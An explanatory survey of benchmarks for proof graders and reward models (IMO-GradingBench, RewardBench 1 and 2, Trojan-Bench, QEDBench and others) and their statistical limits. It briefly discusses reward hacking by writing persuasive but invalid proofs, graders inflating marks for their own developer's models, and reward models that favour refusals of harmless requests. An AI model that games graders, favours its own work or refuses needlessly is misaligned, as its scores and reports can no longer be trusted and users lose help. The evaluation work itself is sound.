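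The rewriting barely changed the mean absolute error, which fell from 17.8% to 17.5%. These figures are not comparable with the 18.4% from 2025, because HyperAgents converts the expert's mark to the mark for its category before measuring the error. A 3 becomes a 1, for example, so a grader that always picks the right category has an error of zero.

Small samples from the benchmark can also mislead. On the 100 test proofs, the original prompt had an accuracy of 67.0%, 11 percentage points higher than on the full set.

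### Why ProofAutoGrader looked so much better

ProofAutoGrader runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the lowest accuracy of the five graders in the 2025 table, but its average marks for whole systems correlated strongly with the experts' averages. Luong and colleagues used it to mark 840 proofs, one by each of 14 systems for each of the 60 problems in IMO-ProofBench, and compared each system's average mark with the experts' average. The Pearson correlation was 0.96 on the 30 basic problems and 0.93 on the 30 advanced ones. Across 170 of Google's internal systems, it was 0.87 on the advanced problems.

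One reason for the contrast is that ProofAutoGrader has a key, whose guidelines override the general standard when the two conflict. The grader has to study this material, check the proof step by step, judge how much progress it makes and then give a mark of 7, 6, 1 or 0.

The other reason is averaging. Suppose that a grader's mark for each proof is the expert's mark plus a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, and that the errors on different proofs are independent. Some errors are too high and others too low, so they partly cancel. Over 30 problems, the standard deviation of the error in a system's average is

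2/√30 ≈ 0.37 points,

or about 5% of the 7-point scale. That is small compared with the differences between the systems. According to the experts, the 14 systems earned between 2.9% and 65.7% of the available points on the advanced problems, with a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points. The expected correlation between the grader's averages and the experts' is therefore about

17/√(17² + 5²) ≈ 0.96.

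So a grader whose marks are typically off by a couple of points could have a correlation at least as high as ProofAutoGrader's 0.93. The calculation is simplified, since real marks must lie between 0 and 7, but it shows that the correlation is a poor guide to the accuracy of a single mark.

A high correlation is easier to achieve when the systems vary widely in ability. Much of the variation comes from the gold-medal Gemini, which scored 65.7%, while the next best system scored 37.6%. Without it, the standard deviation falls to about 10 percentage points, and the same random errors would give a correlation of about 0.9. If the 170 internal systems were closer in ability, that could partly explain their lower correlation.

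### Errors that averaging does not remove

If a grader gives every proof 1 point too many, every system's average will be 1 point too high, however many problems there are. This error will not show up in the correlation with the experts' averages, because adding the same amount to every average does not change the correlation or the ranking.

Errors can also be related without being identical. A system may write in a confident style that the grader tends to mark too generously, for example, which would raise its marks on many problems at once. If the errors on any two of a system's proofs have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the error in its average is

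σ√[(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n],

where σ is the standard deviation for one proof and n is the number of proofs. With σ = 2, n = 30 and ρ = 0.1, the result is 0.72 points, about twice as large as with independent errors. Unlike a bias that applies equally to every system, errors of this kind can change the ranking.

Models do show steady biases in practice. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging*, Google's Gemma-4-31B marked 400 of the benchmark's proofs about 0.5 points too high on average, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash marked them about 0.8 points too low. Repeated runs on half of these proofs gave similar figures. Both biases are larger than the 0.37 points of random error that remain after averaging over 30 problems.

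Luong and colleagues report that ProofAutoGrader generally marks too high but can also mark an unfamiliar method too low. For one geometry problem, a model wrote a proof quite different from the reference solution and the guidelines. The proof's main lemma was false as stated because it omitted the condition that a line segment must keep a fixed direction. With that condition added, the lemma was easy to prove, and the rest of the argument was complete. The expert gave the proof 6 points, and ProofAutoGrader gave it 0.

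Because of such mistakes, Luong and colleagues used expert marks for their main results on IMO-ProofBench and recommend ProofAutoGrader to supplement human marking. Experts are expensive, so others have relied more heavily on the automatic grader. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) describes a system for solving competition problems with existing models and reports mostly automatic marks. Human experts marked one full run with Gemini 2.5 Pro and one with Gemini 3 Pro.

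The researchers who built that system suggest treating a gap between the automatic and human marks as a possible sign of reward hacking, in which a system satisfies a grader without doing the task properly. The 2025 correlations could not rule this out for a new system, because they came from systems that may not have had the chance to exploit a grader. A system that learns to write persuasive but invalid proofs could get high marks from a grader that had ranked all the earlier systems correctly.

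The human marks also show how quickly scores on IMO-ProofBench rose. At the end of November 2025, the gold-medal Gemini still led Luong and colleagues' public table for the advanced problems with 65.7%, compared with 28.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro. By February 2026, the system in *Escaping the Cognitive Well* had overtaken the gold-medal Gemini on expert marks and was second only to Aletheia, a newer Google DeepMind model.

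### Thirty problems and one developer's models

IMO-GradingBench has 1,000 proofs but only 30 problems, or about 33 attempts per problem. A grader that misunderstands a problem may misjudge most of the attempts at it, and such related errors make its measured accuracy less precise. If the verdicts were independent, an accuracy near 50% would have a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. If verdicts on the same problem had a correlation of 0.1, the standard error would be about 3.3 points, the same as with about 240 independent verdicts.

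With that much uncertainty, the 2025 table cannot establish that o3 was a more accurate grader than Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which was 1.5 points behind. Even o3's 3.8-point lead over the gold-medal Gemini is doubtful, although the models marked the same proofs, so the comparison is somewhat more precise than their separate standard errors suggest. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging* estimates such uncertainty by resampling whole problems, with all their proofs.

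Later models may have seen the benchmark in training, since the problems, solutions and expert marks are all public. A model could memorise the marks. It could also remember a solution, in which case it is in effect grading with a reference solution even when the prompt does not include one.

Familiarity with some problems may already have affected models' scores for solving them. xAI's Grok 4 (heavy) scored 76.2% on the six USAMO problems and 11.1% on the 18 new ones. The gold-medal Gemini's scores on the two sets were much closer, at 69.0% and 61.1%, which suggests that harder problems alone don't explain Grok's gap. Luong and colleagues consider that gap a sign of possible overfitting.

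Another limit is that all the proofs come from one developer's models. Other models may make different mistakes or write in a different style, so a grader's skill at marking these proofs may not carry over to others. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging* compared three inexpensive graders on IMO-GradingBench and on 435 proofs written by o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. After correction for chance agreement, DeepSeek-V4-Flash ranked first on IMO-GradingBench and last on the other set, while Gemma went from last to first. The problems and the human markers also differed between the two sets, so the source of the proofs may not be the cause.

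Three of the five graders in the 2025 table were also Gemini models marking proofs by Google's models. They may have been lenient towards familiar writing or missed errors they would have made themselves. The benchmark can't be used to check for this because it has no proofs from other developers' models.

The four categories can also make a reasonable judgement look like a serious mistake. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging*, the instructions allowed the three graders to give only 0, 1, 6 or 7. They therefore had to give a largely sound proof with a real gap either 1, which would fail it along with hopeless attempts, or 6, which would pass it. All three graders passed 45 proofs that the experts had failed, and 32 of those had an expert mark of 4 or 5.

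## How RewardBench tests the choice between responses

RewardBench gives graders two or more responses to the same prompt and counts how often the better one gets the highest score, whereas IMO-GradingBench has them mark one proof at a time. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, released the first version of RewardBench in March 2024 and RewardBench 2 in June 2025. Both versions cover much more than mathematics, including general chat and safety. Researchers use them mainly to test reward models, which learn from the same kind of comparison.

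### How a reward model learns from preferences

A reward model learns from pairs of responses. A person usually labels the better response in each pair, but a program or another model can also do this. Developers typically build a reward model by copying a language model and replacing its final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number, the reward.

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, describe the usual training method. It relies on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. If responses A and B have rewards a and b, the probability that A is the preferred one is

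P = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a)).

Rewards of 5 and 3 differ by 2, which gives a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−2)) ≈ 0.88. Rewards of −1 and −3 give the same probability, because only the difference matters. Adding 10 to every reward would change none of the model's predictions, so a reward means little on its own.

Training adjusts the model to reduce its average loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the labels. For one pair, the loss is

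log(1 + exp(reward of rejected response − reward of preferred response)),

which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labelled choice.

| Preferred reward minus rejected reward | Probability given to the label | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 |

The same small increase in the gap lowers the loss about seven times as much in the last row as in the first. Training therefore adjusts the model most in response to the pairs it ranks in the wrong order.

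A large gap does not always mean a large difference in quality. If 88 out of 100 people prefer A, the average loss is lowest when the gap is 2, whether those people think A is far better or only slightly so. Nearly everyone might prefer a response with one fewer typo, and the model would learn a large gap for a trivial improvement.

Some language models can act as reward models without a new final layer. Developers train them on preference pairs by a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). The implied reward for a response depends on how much more likely the trained model is to write it than the original model was:

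reward = β log(probability under trained model / probability under original model) + constant.

β is a training setting. The constant is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when those responses are compared. Lambert and colleagues tested both kinds of reward model.

### The first RewardBench

Before RewardBench, researchers usually tested a reward model on pairs of responses held back from existing preference data. People disagree about many of those pairs, which limits even a good model to about 60–70% accuracy. Lambert and colleagues wanted pairs in which one response was better for a definite reason, such as a bug or a false statement in the other. They collected 2,985 pairs in four sections, mostly from existing tests.

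| Section | Pairs | Typical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | A strong model's response and a weak model's |
| Chat Hard | 456 | A relevant response and a polished one that answers a slightly different request |
| Safety | 740 | A refusal and a harmful answer, or a helpful answer and a needless refusal |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | A correct solution and a flawed one, in maths or code |

A model gets a pair right if it gives the better response the higher reward, so guessing would get 50% right. Each section's score is an average over its prompts, except that the 447 maths pairs as a group count as much as the 984 code pairs. The original overall score also included the older preference data at half weight, partly because its labels were noisy.

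Parts of the benchmark were easy from the start. One subset pairs GPT-4 Turbo's responses with those of Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model. Small reward models got every pair right on some subsets. In the mid-2024 results, the best model, ArmoRM, scored 89.0 overall, with 96.9% on Chat and 97.3% on Reasoning but only 76.8% on Chat Hard.

By mid-2025, the top RewardBench scores were close to the maximum. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) list an earlier open model at 95.1% and one of their own at 97.8%. They also found that models which improved from about 80% to over 90% on RewardBench did not consistently improve on newer benchmarks. Of the top 20 models, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data, so the high scores came partly from repeating one successful approach with variations.

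Some of the high scores can also be explained more simply, by overlap between the benchmark and the models' training data. In *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*, Lambert compared the benchmark with a set of 80,000 preference pairs that several top models had trained on. The counts add up to 673 matches, 233 of them in the maths subset. A match required only a shared run of seven words, so some may be common phrases, but others were long, distinctive prompts. The overlap seems to have been accidental, since another model had generated the prompts in question, possibly because they were in its own training data. Ai2 flagged the affected models on its leaderboard.

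*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, whose own benchmark is discussed below, reports that among the best reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results when the models were later used in training.

### How RewardBench 2 makes right and wrong responses

For *RewardBench 2*, the second version of the benchmark, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) wanted prompts that developers had not already used to train or test their models. About 70% come from unreleased conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations that users agreed to share. The researchers checked the prompts against twenty common tests and found no overlap. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, although an early version of the paper also gave the total as 1,876. The final version appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026.

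| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the worse responses | Main check on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | They contain false statements | Two language models must agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | They break an explicit constraint | A program, then people |
| Maths | 183 | They reach a wrong answer | Majority vote, then people |
| Safety | 450 | They comply with a request they should refuse | A model with a rubric, then people |
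| Focus | 495 | They answer a different question | People checked the method |
| Ties | 102 | They are wrong, while several others are right | People |

In every domain except Ties, each prompt has one right response and three wrong ones.

For **factuality**, the researchers collected ordinary responses from several models and others from models told to include subtle errors. One wrong description of cricket includes an invented "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting sixes. GPT-4o labelled each response accurate or inaccurate. The researchers then assembled the sets of four, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the most accurate response in each. They discarded the roughly 30% of sets on which the two models disagreed, and people checked only a sample.

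These labels are the least certain in the benchmark, because the two models may miss the same errors. The discarded sets probably included many of the hardest cases. Natural errors were also harder for reward models to detect than deliberate ones, but using only natural errors would have left too few prompts, so the researchers used both.

The labels for **precise instruction following** are more dependable. The researchers added a constraint to each prompt, such as answering without the letter u or ending every sentence with an emoji, and used a program to check which responses obeyed it. All four responses to a prompt come from the same model. Otherwise a grader might have to choose between an excellent answer that broke the constraint and a poor one that obeyed it, and it would be unclear which was better. For the same reason, the researchers removed constraints that made the writing worse,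 including one that required each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet. They then checked by hand that obeying the constraint had not made the correct response worse in some other way.

The **maths** prompts range from school geometry to university calculus, with some physics and chemistry. The researchers sampled five responses from each of several models and took the most common answer as the reference. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, decided which responses matched the reference. Because both steps can fail, the researchers also checked every example themselves. In one example, a triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The three wrong responses call it obtuse, and two of them state that 80° is more than 90°. Wrong responses in this domain have wrong final answers, so it does not test whether a grader can spot an invalid proof of a true result.

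For **safety**, the researchers adapted an existing collection of requests that a model should decline, such as one for a guide to building a homemade tattoo gun. They also adapted the collection's rules for judging compliance. GPT-4o applied the rules, and people then verified every example. Recent models rarely complied with these requests, so some of the wrong responses came from deliberately unsafe models or from models given instructions that bypassed their safeguards.

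The right response in each safety set is the one that declines at least part of the request. A reward model that favoured refusals whatever the request would therefore score well on these sets, even though it could train a chatbot to refuse harmless requests. To guard against this, the first RewardBench included 250 pairs in which the helpful answer was the right one.

**Focus** replaces the old Chat Hard section. A language model rewrote each prompt slightly, and other models' answers to the rewritten versions serve as the wrong responses to the original. For a prompt on the arguments for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, the wrong responses discuss the bomb's effects on diplomacy, the environment and public opinion. They may be accurate and well written, but they answer a different question. The researchers checked that this method worked but did not verify every response, so a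 few of these responses may still answer the original prompt.

### Choosing one response from four

In the five domains with a single right response, a grader scores a point only if it ranks that response above all three others. Guessing succeeds 25% of the time, compared with 50% when there are only two responses, so the scores of a weak grader and a perfect one can differ more.

Choosing from four responses instead of two lowers scores even if the responses are no harder to judge. Suppose a grader ranks 90% of pairs correctly. To choose the right response from four, it has to rank that response above each of the other three. If the results were independent, it would do this 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the time, so its score would fall by 17 points. Malik and colleagues report that leading models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first version, so the format may account for much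 of the drop.

The three comparisons are not independent, because they all involve the same right response. If the grader gives that response too low a reward, it may lose to all three wrong responses, but those three errors fall on a single prompt. Prompts also differ in difficulty. A grader that gets every comparison right on half the prompts and 80% right on the other half has a pairwise accuracy of 90%. Even if its comparisons within each prompt were independent, it would choose the right response from four (1 + 0.8³)/2 ≈ 76% of the time. A grader with a pairwise accuracy of 90% can score anywhere from 70%, if every error falls on a different prompt, to 90%, if the errors always come in threes on the same prompt.

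By the same reasoning, the format cannot explain the whole drop. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B scored 95.1% on the first RewardBench and 76.5% on the second. If its pairwise error rate had stayed at 4.9%, it would have failed on at most 3 × 4.9% = 14.7% of prompts and scored at least 85.3%. At least 8.8 of the 18.6 points it lost must come from something else, such as harder responses. The Ties domain does not explain the loss, because the model scored above its average there.

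Generative judges can either compare all four responses and pick the best, or rate each one separately from 1 to 10. Malik and colleagues tried both methods and reported the better result for each judge, which may slightly overstate the judges' ability. Because the ratings are coarse, responses often tie for first place. A judge gets half a point if the right response is one of two with the top rating, and a quarter of a point if all four have the same rating.

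### Several right answers

The researchers wrote the Ties prompts by hand, with some help from AI models. One prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, which has seven right answers. A good grader should place all of them above any wrong answer without strongly favouring one right answer over another.

The Ties score combines two tests. A reward model passes the first if it gives every right answer a higher reward than every wrong one. It passes the second if the gap between the right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest-rewarded and lowest-rewarded right answers. In this invented example, both reward models pass the first test, but only Model A passes the second.

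| Answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Green | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| Violet | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Brown (wrong) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Lowest right answer minus wrong answer | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Highest right answer minus lowest right answer | 0.8 | 3.5 |

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, Model B's rewards imply that people would prefer "red" to "violet" 97% of the time, but "violet" to "brown" only 62% of the time. A chatbot trained on these rewards would gain more reward by changing "violet" to "red" than by correcting "brown" to "violet", so it might learn to answer "red" every time.

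The second test makes sense for rewards but not for a judge that only picks the best response. Some prompts also have 20 or more responses, so the code for Ai2's *RewardBench* requires generative judges to rate each response separately in the Ties domain. However, *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out Ties, and *VERA* (2026) has its judges choose one response and ignores the gaps. Their averages are not comparable with the published ones, even though all are RewardBench 2 results.

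### The scores

The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so the 102 Ties prompts count as much as the 495 Focus prompts. The table gives some results from the final version of the paper.

| Domain | Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | LMUnit (72B) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | INF-ORM (70B) | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6 | 87.2 | 75.5 | 67.4 | 74.1 | 82.7 |
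| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 54.4 | 61.9 | 57.5 | 41.9 | 41.9 |
| Maths | 77.6 | 72.7 | 89.8 | 85.2 | 69.9 | 74.9 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 91.3 | 88.1 | 90.9 | 96.4 | 89.5 |
| Focus | 98.4 | 96.8 | 80.5 | 84.1 | 90.3 | 86.2 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 90.1 | 81.1 | 80.9 | 86.2 | 83.7 |
| Average | 84.1 | 82.1 | 79.5 | 77.7 | 76.5 | 76.5 |

Skywork's model has only 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, but it beat several much larger models on average. Its lead came mainly from precise instructions and Focus, and it trailed both Gemini models in maths. The best models score close to the maximum on Safety and Focus. Precise instructions were the hardest domain, even though a short program can check most of the constraints.

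The ranking of the two Gemini 2.5 models reversed between versions of the paper. In June 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 77.2 and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro 67.7, which suggested that the cheaper model was a much better judge. In the final version, Pro has gained 12 points and leads by 1.8. At least the earlier Flash score came from a preview release, and the file history of Ai2's *reward-bench* leaderboard records a change that hid preview models. The original ranking is therefore weak evidence of how the finished models compare.

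Liu and colleagues report a higher score, 86.5, for an experimental version of the Skywork model. They trained it on 26 million selected preference pairs, plus some of the 14 million pairs they had rejected, after reversing the labels on those rejected pairs. On six other benchmarks, it also scored higher than every other reward model they compared. Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, found these results suspiciously good, partly because Liu and colleagues had not released the training data.

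Wang looked for signs of overfitting in JudgeBench, another of the seven benchmarks. Its knowledge questions include an instruction to repeat the letter of the answer five times, as in "KKKKK". Wang removed this instruction and the repeated letters, a change that should not affect which response is right. The experimental model's accuracy on these 154 questions fell from 80.5% to 66.9%, a loss of about 21 questions, while four similar models lost only about 5 or 6 percentage points each. This is evidence that the model had adapted to the form of JudgeBench, but it does not prove that the benchmark was in its training data. It is weaker evidence about RewardBench 2, which came out only a month before the model and had mostly new prompts.

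RewardBench 2 has lasted better than its predecessor. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page has results for 188 models and lists the benchmark as not saturated. But the best scores above come from 2025 models, and a current model might do considerably better.

An average can also hide a serious weakness. *VERA* adapted a 14-billion-parameter judge using general preference data. The judge's accuracy on Safety fell from 81% to 57%, but gains elsewhere raised its average from 67.1% to 67.4%. A developer who looked only at the average would have chosen the adapted judge, even though it had become much worse at rejecting harmful answers.

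### What other preference benchmarks test

Several 2024 benchmarks test the same general ability with different material. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes how the 1,327 prompts in one of them, RM-Bench, were divided. For the 129 chat prompts, the wrong response is a good one with factual errors added. Programs check the responses to the 757 code and maths prompts. The safety prompts include 284 harmful requests and 157 that only sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, so a grader cannot do well by always favouring refusals. RM-Bench also presents each right and wrong response in three styles and compares every combination to test whether style outweighs content.

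RMB covers 49 kinds of real-world request and tests both helpfulness and harmlessness. The grader has to pick the better response from a pair or the best one from a larger set. Language models supplied RMB's preference labels, whereas in RewardBench 2 a response is meant to be labelled worse because it contains a definite error.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark with two parts. According to Frick, Li and colleagues in *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, the first part contains 16,038 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous models and vote for the better response. The second contains 2,555 prompts from existing tests with checkable answers, each with 32 responses, which is enough to show whether a grader still chooses well from a large set. Those tests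 are public, so models may have trained on the prompts.

JudgeBench focuses on difficult questions in knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that the benchmark has 350 pairs of responses from GPT-4o and 270 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both responses in a pair come from the same model, so a grader cannot succeed by recognising which model usually does better.

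The choice of benchmark can reverse a ranking. In Liu and colleagues' results, INF-ORM beat GPT-4o by 8 points on the first RewardBench and by nearly 12 on the second. But GPT-4o was ahead by 3.5 points on PPE's human preferences and by 3.3 on RMB, so it was the better of the two at predicting which response users would like.

Malik and colleagues found a much closer relationship between the benchmarks. Across 17 reward models they had trained, RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.97 with the first RewardBench and 0.89 with PPE's human preferences. But three of the 17 were intentionally bad, with RewardBench 2 scores as low as 6%. Without those three, the correlation with PPE's human preferences, calculated from the published scores, falls to about 0.46. Wang notes that in Liu and colleagues' comparison of leading reward models, that correlation was only 0.03. The benchmarks therefore give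 similar results on which models are very bad, but differ much more on which good model is best.

Researchers still use these benchmarks together. *RM-OPD* (October 2026) tests its graders on all or part of eight collections, including both RewardBenches, RM-Bench, RMB and JudgeBench. Newer benchmarks tend to be more specialized. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) covers legal responses, and *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) covers long research reports. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) instead replaces the fixed test set with contests between reward models on the cases where they disagree most.

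### When people prefer different responses

All of these benchmarks except part of PPE give each comparison an intended right choice. Critics object that many real choices have no right answer. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) argues that tests of general quality overlook preferences that depend on the user. *UXBench Pro* (2026) makes a similar criticism of RMB and RewardBench 2.

If 60% of users prefer a short explanation and 40% a long one, a standard reward model minimizes its Bradley–Terry loss by giving the short explanation a reward that is higher by log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. This difference matches the split exactly, but without information about who is asking, the model still ranks the short explanation first for everyone and is wrong about 40% of users. Averaged over many pairs, such disagreement is why accuracy on older preference data had a ceiling of 60–70%.

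Malik and colleagues chose tests with right answers partly to avoid this problem. They think that if a benchmark is built on people's preferences, developers will train models towards the tastes of whoever supplied the labels. A false statement or a broken constraint is a fault regardless of the user's taste. They also left out disputed categories of safety request, and the Ties domain penalizes models for strongly preferring one equally good answer over another.

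This is a good defence of the labels, but only because it excludes the cases that the critics care about. A grader could score 100% on RewardBench 2 and still favour long explanations for users who want short ones. Lambert, who worked on both versions, acknowledged in VentureBeat's *Your AI models are failing in production* that what counts as a good response depends heavily on the user's context and goals, and recommended choosing a model based on the domains that matter for a particular use.

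Testing whether graders can account for differences in taste requires prompts for which the right choice depends on the user. *Personalized RewardBench* uses such prompts, and *RMGAP* (2026) tests how well 24 graders generalize across diverse preferences. For example, the developer of a tutoring system could use RewardBench 2 to find a grader that notices false explanations, but would need a test like these two to learn whether the grader can tell the best explanation for a beginner from the best one for an expert.

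## How well models mark proofs and which errors they miss

In early 2025, some model graders gave nearly half marks to olympiad solutions that had earned almost none from experts. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had 11 models attempt each of the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) four times. Two experts marked every solution. Three of the models then marked the same solutions, using a marking scheme, a verified solution and an example of marking. The table gives average totals out of 42.

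| Solutions by | Experts | Claude 3.7 | o3-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 15.2 | 18.4 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.3 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 18.8 | 23.8 | 7.1 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 21.0 | 19.3 | 12.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 17.1 | 19.5 | 11.1 |
| Average of all 11 | 4.6 | 17.5 | 18.7 | 9.4 |

OpenAI's o3-mini gave its own solutions about 22 times as many points as the experts did. It also gave its highest total to QwQ, an open model from Alibaba that the experts placed near the bottom. The newer o4-mini's scores were closer to the experts' overall, but it gave inflated scores to other OpenAI models, such as o1-pro.

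Most of these solutions deserved few or no marks, so the graders had much more room to give too many marks than too few. A fairer test needs solutions that deserve a range of marks.

### Planted errors, with and without a key

Ospanov and colleagues built such a test, Trojan-Bench, from the same six problems. For each of its 48 solutions, they took a correct proof, picked a target mark at random and introduced errors into the parts worth the points to be lost. Logical gaps were the most common kind of error (27 of 77 labels), followed by misapplied theorems (18) and conceptual errors such as a wrong construction (12). Six labels record no error.

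The researchers tested 20 models or model versions with a key and 14 without one. Each marked every solution 16 times. The table shows the results after averaging those marks and rounding. Kappa is quadratic weighted kappa. Bias is measured in points and is positive when the grader is lenient.

| Grader | Kappa with key | Bias with key | Kappa without key | Bias without key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
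| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.69 | −0.67 | 0.42 | −1.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.68 | +0.44 | 0.43 | −0.25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.65 | +0.23 | 0.52 | −0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 0.59 | +0.98 | 0.48 | −0.63 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.49 | +1.33 | 0.39 | +1.56 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.43 | +1.50 | 0.53 | −0.08 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.31 | +1.92 | 0.43 | −0.92 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.08 | +2.92 | 0.28 | +1.04 |

(Both DeepSeek models were reasoning before they answered. Without reasoning, they did much worse.)

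No grader reached a kappa of 0.70, a minimum that Ospanov and colleagues take from guidelines for automated scoring in education. The best result without a key was 0.53. The two experts had a kappa of 0.76 with each other.

Taking away the key also made most graders harsher. GPT-5 marked about a point too high with a key and more than half a point too low without one. That makes sense, because a grader that isn't given a list of which partial results earn points will probably award few points for them.

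The gap between the best grader and the experts could be due to chance. With 48 solutions, a correlation of about 0.7 has a standard error of roughly (1 − 0.7²)/√47 ≈ 0.07, and kappa should be about as uncertain. The uncertainty is larger than this because there are about eight solutions to each problem, and solutions to the same problem aren't independent. The drop to 0.53 without a key is harder to explain by chance.

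Six problems from one contest are a small sample of olympiad mathematics. Their solutions have been public since 2025, so a model grading without an answer key may still have memorized a solution.

### Why a marking scheme can mislead a grader

Several of the weaker graders agreed better with the experts when they had no key, which is odd, since a key only adds information. One of the USAMO problems shows how this can happen. The task is to prove that if each person can cut a circle of cupcakes into enough groups worth at least 1 to them, the cupcakes can be shared so that everyone gets at least 1 by their own valuation. A correct proof links people to groups of neighbouring cupcakes and uses Hall's theorem, which gives the condition for matching everyone with a different partner.

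One flawed solution, which deserved 0, linked people to single cupcakes instead. If no single cupcake is worth 1 to anyone, there are no links and Hall's theorem gives nothing. Without a key, GPT-5 mini marked the first step as a fatal flaw and gave an average of 0.75. With a key, it gave 5.62. It gave no points for setting up the links, but gave partial credit for using Hall's theorem and for the next step, while noting that both relied on the mistaken setup.

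Ospanov and colleagues attribute this to the form of the marking scheme. Each line describes part of a correct proof, and a flawed proof that names the right theorems in the right order matches those lines closely. Marking line by line also replaces one judgement of the whole argument with several separate ones, so a mistake in the first step no longer removes the points for later steps that depend on it. A grader asked how many of 3 points a solution has earned also tends to start from 3 and deduct a little.

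The way the researchers planted the errors may have made this worse. Every flawed solution is an edited copy of a correct one, so it fits the marking scheme unusually well. Ospanov and colleagues also tested Qwen3.5-27B, with its reasoning switched off, on ProofBench, a set of model-written proofs without planted errors. Its kappa there was 0.80 with a key and 0.49 without. On the USAMO solutions, its kappa was only 0.36 with a key. Kappa depends on the spread of marks, but the model's typical error was also much larger on the USAMO solutions, at 3.0 points compared with 1.8 on ProofBench.

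Planted errors are often easier to catch than natural ones, as earlier comparisons found for database answers. The ones in Trojan-Bench seem to have been harder, at least for a grader with a key. The reversal on Trojan-Bench is therefore a reason for caution about flawed proofs that closely imitate a known solution, but only weak evidence against using keys in general.

### Lenient in one subject, strict in another

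A university proof may use theory from a whole course, far more than olympiad problems need. *QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) collected 272 problems from ten university subjects, including graph theory and complex analysis, and had five models write more than 1,300 proofs. Forty-eight experts spent over 1,000 hours marking the proofs from 0 to 1. A mark of at least 0.9 counted as a pass, which allowed small gaps in the explanation. Seven models then marked the same proofs.

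The table shows results for three of these judges. In the last column, the figure for DeepSeek-V3 is the published one, and those for the other two judges are calculated from their other figures.

| Judge | Proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed | Correct proofs failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 67.7% | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% |

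DeepSeek-V3's pass rate is the closest to the experts', partly because its mistakes offset each other. Passing flawed proofs raised the rate by about 13 percentage points, and failing correct ones lowered it by about 8. GPT-5.2 Pro made fewer mistakes of both kinds, but the experts had failed about one in six of the proofs it passed.

Whether the models marked too high or too low depended on the subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick marked 0.36 too high on average and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Max 0.30 too high. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and xAI's Grok 4 marked about 0.15 too low. Gonzalez and colleagues think that the models gave too much credit to rigorous-looking arguments in combinatorics, and took marks off in complex analysis for omitting steps that any specialist would accept as standard.

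A simpler explanation for part of this pattern may be that the share of correct proofs varies by subject. Suppose a judge passes 40% of flawed proofs and fails 10% of correct ones in every subject. Where 95% of the proofs are correct, it passes 87.5% of them and looks harsh. Where only 30% are correct, it passes 55% and looks very lenient. The solvers' results differed about this much. In combinatorics, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 27% of problems and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on 9%, while the models were nearly perfect on the more routine parts of analysis. Error rates for correct and flawed proofs within each subject would distinguish the two explanations better than average bias does.

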